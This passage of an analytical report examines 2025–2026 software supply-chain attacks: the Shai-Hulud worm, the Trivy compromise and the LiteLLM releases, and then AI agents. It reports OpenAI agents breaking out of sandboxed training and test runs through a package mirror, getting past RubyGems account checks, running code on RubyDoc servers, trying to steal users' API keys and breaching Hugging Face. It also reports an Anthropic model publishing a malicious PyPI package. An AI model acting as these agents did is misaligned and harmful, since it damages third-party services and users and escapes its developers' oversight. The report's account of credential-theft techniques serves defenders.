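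This second wave is the best evidence that CI had become the main way these attacks spread. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports an analysis by Wiz in which 23% of the leaked files came from developers' machines and the rest from CI servers and similar infrastructure. Of the infected machines, 87% ran Linux, and 76% of the infections were in containers, as one would expect of build servers.

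In the Nx attack, by contrast, 85% of the infected systems ran macOS, so most were probably developers' laptops. The difference between the attacks was smaller than it looks. The Nx malware published what it had stolen only if GitHub's command-line tool was installed and could create a repository. Laptops were more likely to meet those conditions, and the count would miss build servers that ran the code without leaking anything. The November figures may also be biased, because two packages accounted for more than 60% of infections and may have had unusually many CI users. Still, that is unlikely to fully explain November's three-to-one majority.

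CI also helps a worm spread because build servers usually reinstall dependencies for every build, whereas a developer might install a package once and keep it for months.

Developers' machines became a more important source of infections after the registries had cleaned up. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* traced over 90% of the late infections to a malicious version of one code-editor extension. The extension registry had withdrawn that version on 26 November and restored the previous one, but editors that already had the malicious version kept it because the restored one had a lower version number. Wiz was still reporting the problem to the extension's owners on 23 December.

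### How many packages each package infects

The multiplication factor is the average number of new packages that each compromised package directly compromises. If it stays above one, each round of spreading is bigger than the last, and if it stays below one, the outbreak dies out. A package whose code never publishes anything has a factor of zero, however many machines run it.

The November wave has the clearest starting point. *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025) dates the first compromise to 03:16 GMT on 24 November and lists 37 packages in the first group. The worm reached packages from the software companies PostHog, within about 55 minutes, and Postman, roughly an hour later. Datadog counted 796 packages in total, so the first 37 led to 759 more, or about 20.5 each.

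That is not yet the multiplication factor, because nobody has published how many rounds it took. If the factor *m* was the same in each of *k* rounds, then

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ ≈ 20.5

which gives a factor of about 20 if there was one round, 4 if there were two, 2.3 if there were three and 1.8 if there were four. A factor of exactly one would have needed more than twenty rounds. Since the worm made its first jumps in about an hour and went on spreading for days, a single round is very unlikely. The factor was probably somewhere between one and four while the worm was growing, and it must have fallen below one as GitHub removed packages and maintainers changed their credentials.

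The average number of packages that each package infected, taken over the whole outbreak, does not measure how fast the outbreak grew. Every package outside the first group has exactly one source, so the average is 759 divided by 796, or 0.95. It would be below one for any outbreak that has ended, however fast it spread.

Counting packages is also a questionable way to measure the worm's spread, since it moves between credentials. Of the first 37 packages, 36 belonged to one organisation, AsyncAPI. *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem* summarises a later campaign in which one compromised maintainer account was used to publish malicious versions of more than 300 packages. A high factor per package may therefore mean that the worm found many victims, or one victim with many packages. Defenders would learn more from the number of new accounts compromised through each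 compromised account, but published totals are almost always given in packages or versions.

There is better evidence on how many credentials a worm could find. SC Media reports that GitGuardian found 33,185 distinct secrets on the compromised machines it studied, 3,760 of them still valid. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than a hundred. A worm needs only one secret that lets it publish a package, though most of these would not.

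### GitHub tightens the rules for publishing

Trusted Publishing leaves no stored publishing token in the build for malware to find, but before these attacks GitHub let projects adopt it at their own pace. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (September 2025) says that attackers "are not waiting" and announces stricter rules. npm would accept only three ways of publishing: from a developer's own machine with a second proof of identity, with a token that expires after seven days, or through Trusted Publishing.

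A seven-day limit would have helped against attackers who wait before using stolen tokens, as someone could have done with those from Nx. It does much less against a worm that uses a token within the hour. In December, after the second wave, GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) added plans for staged publishing, in which a release, including one made by a worm, waits until an owner approves it. npm introduced this as an option for maintainers in May 2026.

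GitHub's view of where attacks begin had also changed. In a later post, GitHub wrote that they "often start by compromising a workflow on GitHub Actions" and steal secrets there to reach more projects. Attackers still registered misspelled package names and waited for someone to install them, but the attacks that spread furthest no longer fit that pattern. In March 2026, for example, attackers compromised the security scanner Trivy and used it to reach other projects, including the Python library LiteLLM.

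### Malware with a valid attestation

The worm returned in May 2026, now on PyPI as well as npm. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, by the security company Mend.io, counts 172 packages and 403 versions in this wave and reports that it was attributed to a group called TeamPCP. Elsewhere, Mend.io says the wave spanned 48 hours. It was much smaller than November's wave, but GitHub's new rules may not be the reason, since the size of an outbreak can also depend on whose credentials the worm finds first.

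GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mflux-Streamlit package* (2026) describes a PyPI package that someone with maintainer access made malicious on 7 June, as part of a coordinated copycat attack. The malicious code was in a .pth file, so it ran whenever Python started, and blocking install scripts would not have stopped it.

In late August another variant got into a release of an npm package that generates code for web applications. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the variant ran at installation, collected cloud credentials and republished itself on npm, RubyGems and PyPI. Many developers and companies publish in more than one language, so a build server with credentials for all three registries can pass the infection from a JavaScript package to a Ruby or Python one, whose users have no reason to follow warnings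 about npm.

The release also came with valid npm provenance. Provenance is npm's form of attestation, a signed statement of which source and build workflow produced a package file. A year earlier, its absence had given the Nx attacker away. The malicious Nx versions had none, because the attacker had published them with a stolen token from outside the project's build system, and the Nx team could tell at once that they had not come from there. (npm installed them anyway, since it does not require provenance.)

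The August release would have passed that check. An attestation proves which workflow built a file, but not that the workflow was clean at the time. If an attacker can alter the source code, a build step or any other input to the workflow, the workflow will produce a malicious file with a genuine signature. The tj-actions attack had already shown that a project's build can run hostile code without any change to the project itself.

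GitHub describes a less obvious attack through the build cache, a store of files from earlier builds that a project's workflows can share to avoid repeating work. An attacker who gets code to run in a minor workflow can put altered files in the cache, and the workflow that publishes releases may later use them. In June 2026 GitHub stopped workflows started by untrusted users from writing to the shared cache. This closes one route, but an attacker who steals a maintainer's account still has others.

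Trusted Publishing has the same limit. It leaves no stored token to steal, but malicious code inside the authorised workflow can publish with the workflow's short-lived credential. Both measures are good at exposing an attacker who has to publish from outside that workflow. Since the August release, a valid attestation is a much weaker reason to trust a package. A sudden stop in using Trusted Publishing is still a good reason for suspicion, and GitHub notes that researchers investigate when this happens.

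## March 2026: a compromised security scanner leads to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known security flaws. Developers run it on their own code, their dependencies or the finished product they are about to ship, and it lists the components that need fixing. It differs from a package scanner, which looks for malware in strangers' uploads.

The obvious time to scan is just before a release, so many projects run Trivy in their CI jobs, some of which also publish the release. Trivy doesn't need the publishing credentials in those jobs, but it can often read them.

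### How attackers took over Trivy

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when someone exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub workflows and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the replacement took a few days, and an attacker could have used a working token during that time to read the new credentials.

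On 19 March, at 17:43 UTC, the attacker moved version tags to malicious code, as in the tj-actions attack. This affected 76 of the 77 tags of trivy-action, which projects use to run Trivy on GitHub, and all seven tags of a companion action, setup-trivy. The attacker also used a hijacked service account to start Trivy's release process, which published a malicious version of Trivy itself.

The altered action first searched the build machine for credentials and then ran the real scan, so its output looked normal to users.

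Aqua Security says the attack was contained at 20:38 UTC, about three hours after it began. But its own list of exposure periods shows that the malicious program was available until 21:42, and that trivy-action stayed dangerous until 05:40 the next morning, almost twelve hours after the attacker moved its tags. The attacker still had access then, and on 22 March published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

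It is unclear why one trivy-action tag was not changed. Aqua credits a GitHub feature that locks releases against changes, but the same account also says the attacker left the tag alone because it already pointed to the code the malicious versions were based on. GitHub's "Immutable" badge is poor evidence that a tag is safe, because it appeared beside the poisoned tags too, possibly because the attacker had locked them after moving them. Pinning the action to a commit hash instead of a tag would have protected workflows from the moved tags.

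Aqua's commercial products did not include the malicious version. Aqua builds them separately and adopts open-source Trivy releases only after a delay and a review, which works much like a dependency cooldown.

Nobody has published a good count of the projects that ran the malicious Trivy. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) says a small number of the foundation's projects used the action in their builds. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives an unattributed estimate of at least 1,000 affected corporate software environments.

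### How LiteLLM lost its publishing token

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs call more than a hundred AI models from different companies through one interface. Many organisations also run it as a gateway, a server that handles all their requests to AI models. LiteLLM is an attractive target because the gateway stores the keys for each provider.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explained how the project lost its token (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). LiteLLM used CircleCI, a CI service, and every build step shared one environment. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to stores of Docker images (ready-to-run bundles of software). The scanning step used Trivy without pinning its version. When a compromised copy ran, it could read the publishing credentials and everything else in the environment.

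LiteLLM could have prevented the theft by pinning Trivy to a clean version, scanning in a separate environment that had no publishing token, or using Trusted Publishing, which would have left no stored PyPI token to steal.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, five days after the Trivy tags moved, the attacker used the token to upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. Neither went through LiteLLM's release process, and the project found nothing malicious in its main source code, so reading the repository would not have revealed the attack.

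The two versions ran their harmful code at different times. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 contained a credential stealer in the code for the gateway, so a program that used LiteLLM only as a library might never have loaded it. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, so the stealer ran whenever Python started. PyPI's statement that the malware ran on installation is therefore a simplification, at least for 1.82.7.

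### Two and a half hours on PyPI

An engineer who had noticed a problem on his own machine was the first to report the malware. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) names him as Callum McMahon of FutureSearch. He first suspected that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was stuck in a loop. He then used the agent to investigate and had found the malicious file by 11:40 UTC. According to FutureSearch, a fresh download in an isolated container at 11:58 showed that PyPI was still distributing the file, and the company emailed PyPI.

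An automated scanner, Package Analysis, may have caught the malware 43 minutes before FutureSearch's email. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, includes the scanner's finding on version 1.82.8, timestamped 11:15 UTC. The database did not import the finding until two days later. If the timestamp shows when the scanner detected the malware, a quarantine at that moment would have cut the exposure time by about three quarters.

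PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives exposure times for LiteLLM and Telnyx, a package for using a communications company's services. PyPI traces both attacks to the Trivy compromise.

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1h 19m | 1h 12m | 2h 32m |
| Telnyx | 1h 45m | 1h 57m | 3h 42m |

(The LiteLLM total is a minute more than the sum of its parts, presumably because of rounding.)

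PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM and says they sped up its response. PyPI automatically quarantined Telnyx once reports from trusted reporters carried enough weight. Measured from the first report, this took 45 minutes longer than the response to LiteLLM. Telnyx may have had fewer people looking at it, and an automatic rule that needs several reports cannot act until they arrive. One case of each is too few to compare the two methods.

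Users who relied on LiteLLM's GitHub page could have missed the warning. In an update at 13:03 UTC, FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported that the project owner's account had closed the public discussion of the malware and that hundreds of bots were flooding it with spam. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attacker controlled the account. Closing the GitHub discussion did not affect reports to PyPI.

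### Why other accounts say 40 minutes

LiteLLM's notice says the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, and HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives roughly 45, from the upload at 10:39 to the quarantine at about 11:25.

All three are meant to measure the time from upload to quarantine, as PyPI's figure does, but they must be too short, because FutureSearch downloaded the malware from PyPI at 11:58, more than half an hour after it had supposedly been quarantined. That download came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which matches PyPI's time for the first report. PyPI's total puts the quarantine at about 13:11 UTC.

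In its notice, LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. This longer period ends when LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the affected versions. It is a sensible precaution, but the malware was available to install from PyPI for less time than that.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* also produced a low download count because it assumed an exposure of only 46 minutes. It used PyPI's public download data to count about 47,000 downloads in that time (46,996 according to Willison, 2026), while PyPI counted over 119,000 across the full exposure. These are about 1,020 and 780 downloads a minute, so most of the difference in the totals comes from the length of the period.

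### From installs per minute to affected machines

PyPI used the download count to estimate how many installations had taken the newest version of LiteLLM instead of keeping to an older one. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so that is roughly 1,500 to 2,000 installs a minute. Over the 152 minutes of exposure, one would expect

1,500 × 152 ≈ 230,000 to 2,000 × 152 ≈ 300,000 installs.

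The 119,000 malicious downloads are between 40% and 52% of that, close to PyPI's estimate of 40–50%. InfoQ's figure of about 3 million downloads a day gives about 38%.

The true share may have been even lower. The attack took place on a Tuesday during European working hours, when installs were probably above the weekly average. The estimate also counts installs rather than projects, so a project that rebuilds every few minutes affects it far more than one that builds once a week.

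FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. This is compatible with PyPI's lower figure. Library authors usually accept a range of versions so that their package works alongside others, but the application that installs those libraries can still fix an exact version. LiteLLM's official Docker image did this, and its users escaped the March attack.

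The number of affected machines was probably well below the 119,000 downloads. One busy project's CI jobs could account for dozens of downloads in two and a half hours. The total also covers two versions, so anyone who installed both is counted twice. Many copies of 1.82.7 would never have run the stealer because nothing loaded the gateway code.

A participant in *liteLLM compromised?*, a discussion on the Python community's forum, objects that news reports count mirrors' downloads as victims. This objection matters a great deal for an obscure package with 600 downloads, but even several times the automated downloads that Tenable measured would be a tiny part of 119,000 downloads. Repeated installs by real projects inflate the count more than mirrors do, while company caches lower it.

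*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of CI pipelines. The number of organisations is plausible, at about 48 downloads each. The number of pipelines is harder to believe because it exceeds the number of downloads. Caches might explain some of the gap, or the figure may include pipelines that could have used the stolen credentials without running the malware.

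### How far the second stage went

LiteLLM and Telnyx are the best-documented second-stage victims of the Trivy compromise. Malware in their packages then collected users' credentials. Aqua Security also warned that attackers were using stolen npm tokens to spread malware on the registry, but gave no count.

The link to the security company Checkmarx is less certain. On 23 March, researchers at Wiz found that the GitHub action for KICS, a Checkmarx tool that checks configuration files for security problems, had been compromised. (Aqua mistakenly calls KICS its own product.) HackerNoon says that the attackers hijacked all of the action's 35 tags and, on the same day, also hit extensions on OpenVSX, a registry of add-ons for code editors. LiteLLM later told users to look for traffic to a domain containing Checkmarx's name, which suggests that the same group was involved. But Aqua describes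 the KICS attack as "parallel" and does not say that it used credentials stolen through Trivy.

The group is probably TeamPCP, whose name appears in the Trivy malware. Aqua notes that someone else could have put the name there, but considers the attribution plausible because the methods resemble the group's earlier work.

One company, the AI training recruiter Mercor, is known to have linked a cyberattack on itself to the LiteLLM compromise. CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report of 31 March in which Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, reported the attack. If Mercor is right, the chain runs from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor, and Mercor could have been affected without using Trivy itself. Other companies may have been in the same position without saying so, or without knowing which of their suppliers had leaked a credential.

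### LiteLLM again, in October

LiteLLM responded to the March attack by rebuilding its release process. It split tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments and began pinning its build tools. It adopted Trusted Publishing, as did Telnyx, and started signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from. LiteLLM released the first version from the new process on 30 March.

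On 21 October, that process published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM staff had put in a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal platform where AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. Staff soon noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key.

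The platform needed a GitHub token to submit the agents' proposals. It used one that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so the token gave access to every repository. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token.

The attacker then ran workflows in LiteLLM's repositories to steal more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found that the workflows ran eleven days before the malicious release. LiteLLM could have caught the intrusion during those eleven days, but it discovered the attack only after the release was public.

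A release normally needed one engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule so it could publish fixes more often, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections on the release repository and pointed it at malicious code, then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

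Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token alone could have removed the approval rule, even if the company had kept the rule strict. The security controls were therefore not very independent, although an early LiteLLM statement, reproduced in LiteLLM (2026), said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang think the attacker used several accounts mainly to look less suspicious.

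The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI had blocked it by 13:23, so it was available for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. Detection took about as long as in March, but the block came much sooner after detection. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use.

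The Docker images, which had been safe in March, were affected this time. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that several tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to infected images. The images stayed available until 14:20 UTC, almost an hour longer than the PyPI package, because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them.

The spring changes probably closed the route used in March, when a stolen PyPI token was enough to publish from anywhere. In October the attacker had to take over the official publishing process, so the malware came with everything users had learned to look for, including a genuine signature. In November, LiteLLM switched to a signing method that doesn't need a stored key. This makes it harder to steal what is needed to sign a release, but it would not have stopped the October attack, in which LiteLLM's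 own system signed the release.

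## May to July 2026: services that processed what OpenAI's agents uploaded

People carried out the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks and chose those projects for the credentials they could steal. In May 2026, AI agents began uploading packages to RubyGems, apparently to read some web pages. Many of the packages had few or no downloads, but their code still ran on the servers of a website that builds documentation for Ruby programmers.

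### The flood of 11 and 12 May

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the first of these packages to 5 May. The agents submitted more than 2,000 packages over 11 and 12 May, about three times the usual daily rate of new projects on PyPI, a larger registry.

RubyGems asks new users to confirm an email address, but Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had bypassed this check and opened accounts in bulk to publish from. Maciej Mensfeld, of Mend.io and the RubyGems security team, found a flaw in the account system while investigating how anyone could publish so quickly. He prepared a fix, but according to Mend.io's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, thousands of new accounts appeared before it went live.

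On 12 May RubyGems closed registration. It first called the traffic a DDoS attack, a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a service. Nearly a day later, SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that registration would probably stay closed for another two or three days while the maintainers tightened the limits on creating accounts. On 13 May RubyGems said that the spam had stopped and that it had removed more than 500 malicious packages. It reopened registration on 16 May.

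The agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May, and another 83 on 18 June. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June uploads took three hours, or about two minutes each.

Counts of the packages range from 120 to "tens of thousands", largely because they cover different things. The security company Socket, for example, counted only a cluster of packages that collected pages from British councils' websites. The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) describes this cluster, which Socket named GemStuffer (a gem is a Ruby package).

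| Count | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 120 | Mend.io | The first batch, which Mend.io's scanner flagged on 11 May |
| More than 150 | Socket, in The Hacker News | The GemStuffer cluster |
| More than 500 | RubyGems, in Kitts and colleagues | Malicious packages that RubyGems had removed by 13 May |
| More than 2,000 | Kitts and colleagues | Packages they attribute to OpenAI's agents on 11–12 May |
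| "Tens of thousands" | Mend.io | Everything uploaded from the bulk-created accounts, including empty placeholders |

Mend.io's highest figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Its engineer, Mensfeld, was working on the response and may have seen uploads that RubyGems deleted before anyone could copy them. Kitts and colleagues worked months later from publicly available packages, so they would have missed those uploads. But Mensfeld wrote on 12 May of "hundreds of packages", and Mend.io published its figure during the clean-up, in an article that also promotes its scanner. More than 2,000 is a well-supported minimum. The true total could be much higher if most of the flood consisted of empty packages, but for now Mend.io is the only source for that.

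### How RubyDoc.info came to run the packages

RubyDoc.info automatically builds documentation pages for every package on RubyGems, so programmers can look up a package without installing it. It uses a tool called YARD, which lets a package supply its own build settings, including the names of Ruby scripts in the package for YARD to run. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) calls this a design quirk, which seems fair. The feature worked as intended, but it let anyone who could publish a package run code on RubyDoc's servers.

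Aaron Patterson, a core contributor to Ruby, examined the packages and confirmed that the code had run this way, according to *AI agents attacked RubyGems, and nobody noticed for months* (Heaton, 2026).

The agents' scripts fetched public meeting calendars and agenda pages from councils including Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Socket found that the scripts then published the pages on RubyGems inside new packages. An agent could therefore use RubyDoc's servers to fetch web pages and download the results from the registry.

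Kitts and colleagues do not know why the agents chose such a roundabout method, because only OpenAI has the agents' reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the agents could reach a package registry but not the open web. OpenAI's technical report on its later Hugging Face incident describes a comparable case from 8 May. An agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents, but OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible by blocking the agent's internet access. The agent kept trying for a long time and eventually tried to break into one of the few tools it had. An agent with a similar task and access to RubyGems would have had a reason to do what these agents did.

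Willison (2026) quotes a comment that one agent left in its package. In it, the agent calls the code a "malicious crawler/exfil" (exfiltration, or smuggling data out) for Southwark documents that works through RubyDoc. The word "malicious" is weak evidence of a hostile aim, since the model may just have used the usual label for such scripts. The mention of RubyDoc is more informative because it shows that the agent knew whose server would run its code.

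The packages had a very small known reach, given how many there were. RubyDoc is the only service known to have run their code in a way that benefited the agents, though an agent needs only one machine to fetch a web page. Mend.io wrote that some packages contacted government websites "once installed", so its own test machines probably ran a few as well.

### The attempt on other people's publishing keys

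The agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) dates the attempt to 12 May. An API key, like the npm token stolen from Nx, lets a program act on behalf of an account. Keys with publishing rights would have let the agents send code to people who already used the key owners' packages.

Reading council pages did not require anyone else's key. One possible explanation is that RubyGems closed registration on the same day, so an agent without an account may have looked for an existing one. This is a guess, and it works only if registration closed before the agent started looking.

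The flaw was unknown at the time. Luke Marshall of Truffle Security found it independently and describes it in *Securing the Supply Chain*. RubyGems announced the flaw on 22 July, more than two months after the agents tried to exploit it.

The cause was a caching error that could give one account's key to somebody else for up to an hour. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) explains that the error affected people who signed in with old versions of the Ruby package manager. Those versions still accounted for 18% of sign-ins through the package manager's sign-in command. Until December 2020, the error had affected every version.

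Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs RubyGems, found no sign in its access logs that anyone had used a leaked key maliciously, and no user had reported misuse. But the logs cover only a recent period, and the agents' attempt came 71 days before the advisory, so the relevant entries may have been gone. Kitts and colleagues could not tell from the packages whether the attempt succeeded.

The agents seem unlikely to have published much under other people's names, because some of those people would probably have noticed. The agents could still have obtained keys they never used, which a search for malicious use might not reveal.

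### What defenders made of it in May

Mend.io was sure that a person was behind the attack ("Someone planned this"), because so many of the packages contacted the same kind of government website. The company thought the attacker wanted to overwhelm RubyGems by creating publisher accounts faster than the registry could check them.

This inference was reasonable for a human attacker, because people acting separately would rarely all choose to collect council agendas through a Ruby registry, but it is weak for agents. Many copies of one model, working on similar tasks under the same restrictions, can choose the same method and similar targets without anyone planning it. They can also share what works, as OpenAI's agents did elsewhere that month.

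Some of the packages tried to find weaknesses in RubyGems itself, which made a planned attack more plausible. Mensfeld said the packages were "mostly targeting us", and SecurityWeek reported that the target appeared to be the registry, not its users. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* named Mend.io as the main target, probably because it took "us" to mean Mensfeld's employer. Risky Bulletin's headline, *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*, named staff as the target. Marty Haught of Ruby Central was more cautious and called the episode a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign".

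Socket came closest to understanding what the packages did. Because they were repetitive and noisy and had few downloads, it concluded that they used the registry to move data out and were not meant to infect large numbers of developers. But attackers normally exfiltrate secrets from a victim's network, and the data here consisted of pages that were already public. The Hacker News wrote at the time that the end goals were unclear for this reason.

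Defenders correctly described the packages' behaviour within days but did not identify a motive that explained it. They were looking for someone who would gain from having the data, and a model trying to complete a lookup task was not yet an obvious suspect.

### How the packages led to OpenAI

Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx published their findings on 11 September and credited Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Von Arx heads the Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit research group.

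The researchers ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it rated them as entirely AI-generated. They took this as evidence that agents were involved, though not OpenAI's agents in particular. It is fairly weak evidence even of that, because human attackers also use AI models to write code.

Hundreds of the packages had "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI, in their names. Fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address that began with "openai". Anyone can enter these details, just as anyone could have put TeamPCP's name into the Trivy malware, so they would have been weak evidence for accusing OpenAI in May.

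The best evidence came from a different incident. Earlier in September, three of the same people (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx) and a fourth author had reported that AI agents took over a little-used German wiki in May and used it as a message board. The agents were working on timed web-lookup tasks, and they asked one another for answers and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

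The agents on RubyGems behaved much like the wiki agents. In June they tried to reach 49 of the same files. In May they sought different files, mostly from British councils, but the files were similar in kind and the agents used the same methods to retrieve them. For example, 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Willison considers this overlap the most convincing part of the case. A hoaxer could have invented the package names, but would also have had to find an obscure wiki and copy its agents' habits months before anyone publicly connected them with OpenAI.

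The 49 shared files are direct evidence only about the June uploads, which were a small fraction of the total. Muncaster attributes the files to "the agents" in general, which makes the link to the May flood look stronger than it was. For May, the researchers had to rely on the names and the similar methods. Their case was still good, but it was circumstantial, and Constantin notes that they acknowledged this.

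OpenAI then confirmed its involvement. It said its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", and that it was still reviewing what they had done during training and evaluation. It is still unclear how many of the packages were theirs, and RubyGems said publicly that it could not tell who had written them. If Mend.io's count of tens of thousands is right, most of the packages still have no confirmed author.

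"Benign" accurately describes the tasks, such as looking up the date of a council meeting, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can judge. The word does not fit the methods, since the agents ran code on RubyDoc's servers without permission, got around RubyGems' account checks and tried to steal keys. RubyGems had to turn away new users for four days, and its security team spent hours on the flood. OpenAI addresses none of this in its statement, as Muncaster quotes it.

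### What four months without an attribution cost

Knowing in May who was responsible would have changed little in the first few days, because RubyGems would still have needed to close registration, delete the packages and repair its account system.

The delay mattered more for the API keys. OpenAI held the only full record of what its agents had tried, including their reasoning. If it had shared that record with RubyGems in May, the registry could have fixed the caching error about ten weeks earlier and searched its logs while they still covered the attempt. Some of the evidence may since have been lost.

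RubyGems could also have asked OpenAI to stop its agents before the June uploads, in which the agents tested ways of reaching a dataset from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI already had some warning, because one of its internal teams had noticed around 26 May that agents were getting internet access they were not supposed to have. Those agents were using a different route, but a wider search for ways agents were getting online might also have found the RubyGems route.

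Security firms continued to catalogue the packages as ordinary malware. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), a database entry that originated with the firm ReversingLabs, lists one of the "oai" packages as malicious code. The entry dates from 7 July, eight weeks after the flood. The label was correct and would help a company block the package, but it did not indicate that more packages might come from the same source.

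The Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible for the attack. Willison thinks that either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records after the later incidents, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. He considers both possibilities bad.

Ignorance is the more plausible explanation for the early months. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet grasp the significance of the agents' communication with one another, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Ignorance is harder to accept for August, because by then OpenAI had investigated a serious intrusion by its own agents and had strong reason to look for others.

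### The dataset workers at Hugging Face

That intrusion hit Hugging Face, a website where people publish AI models and datasets. Servers called workers automatically open uploaded datasets so that visitors can look at the first few rows without downloading the whole dataset.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. It had installed an internal package mirror so that agents could get software without direct internet access, but the agents used the mirror to share messages with each other and then to reach the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their test tasks.

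On 11 July an agent published a dataset on Hugging Face, using an account whose credentials were exposed online. A production worker that processed the dataset disclosed files from its own machine, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The worker had not yet run any commands for the agent. Agents in other test runs repeated the method and shared the stolen credentials with each other. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

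Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity internally on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Attribution took nine days from the dataset's upload, compared with four months for RubyGems. The main difference was that OpenAI's own investigators traced the Hugging Face attack, while outsiders had to piece together the RubyGems episode from abandoned packages.

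Both services processed the agents' uploads so that Ruby programmers could read documentation without building it and researchers could look at a dataset without downloading it. To offer this for everything on the site, each service has to open files that no user has requested, much as package scanners did with Claude's upload to PyPI. Careful users could not have prevented either incident, and the obscurity of the packages and the dataset made no difference, because the uploads took effect without any user opening them.

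The access the agents gained depended on what each service's machines could reach. The agents mostly used RubyDoc's servers to browse the web. Hugging Face's worker machines also held credentials for the company's production systems, so a dataset that should have produced a preview of a few rows led to a much wider intrusion.

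## July 2026: Claude's malicious package and the fifteen scanners

On 18 July 2026, a week after an OpenAI agent uploaded its dataset to Hugging Face, an Anthropic model published a malicious package called mlflow-ui on PyPI. The package ran on fifteen machines, and as a result the model got into a security company's live database. Anthropic did not notice until it reviewed its old test runs. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and found this incident and two others the next day.

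### The exercise and the missing package

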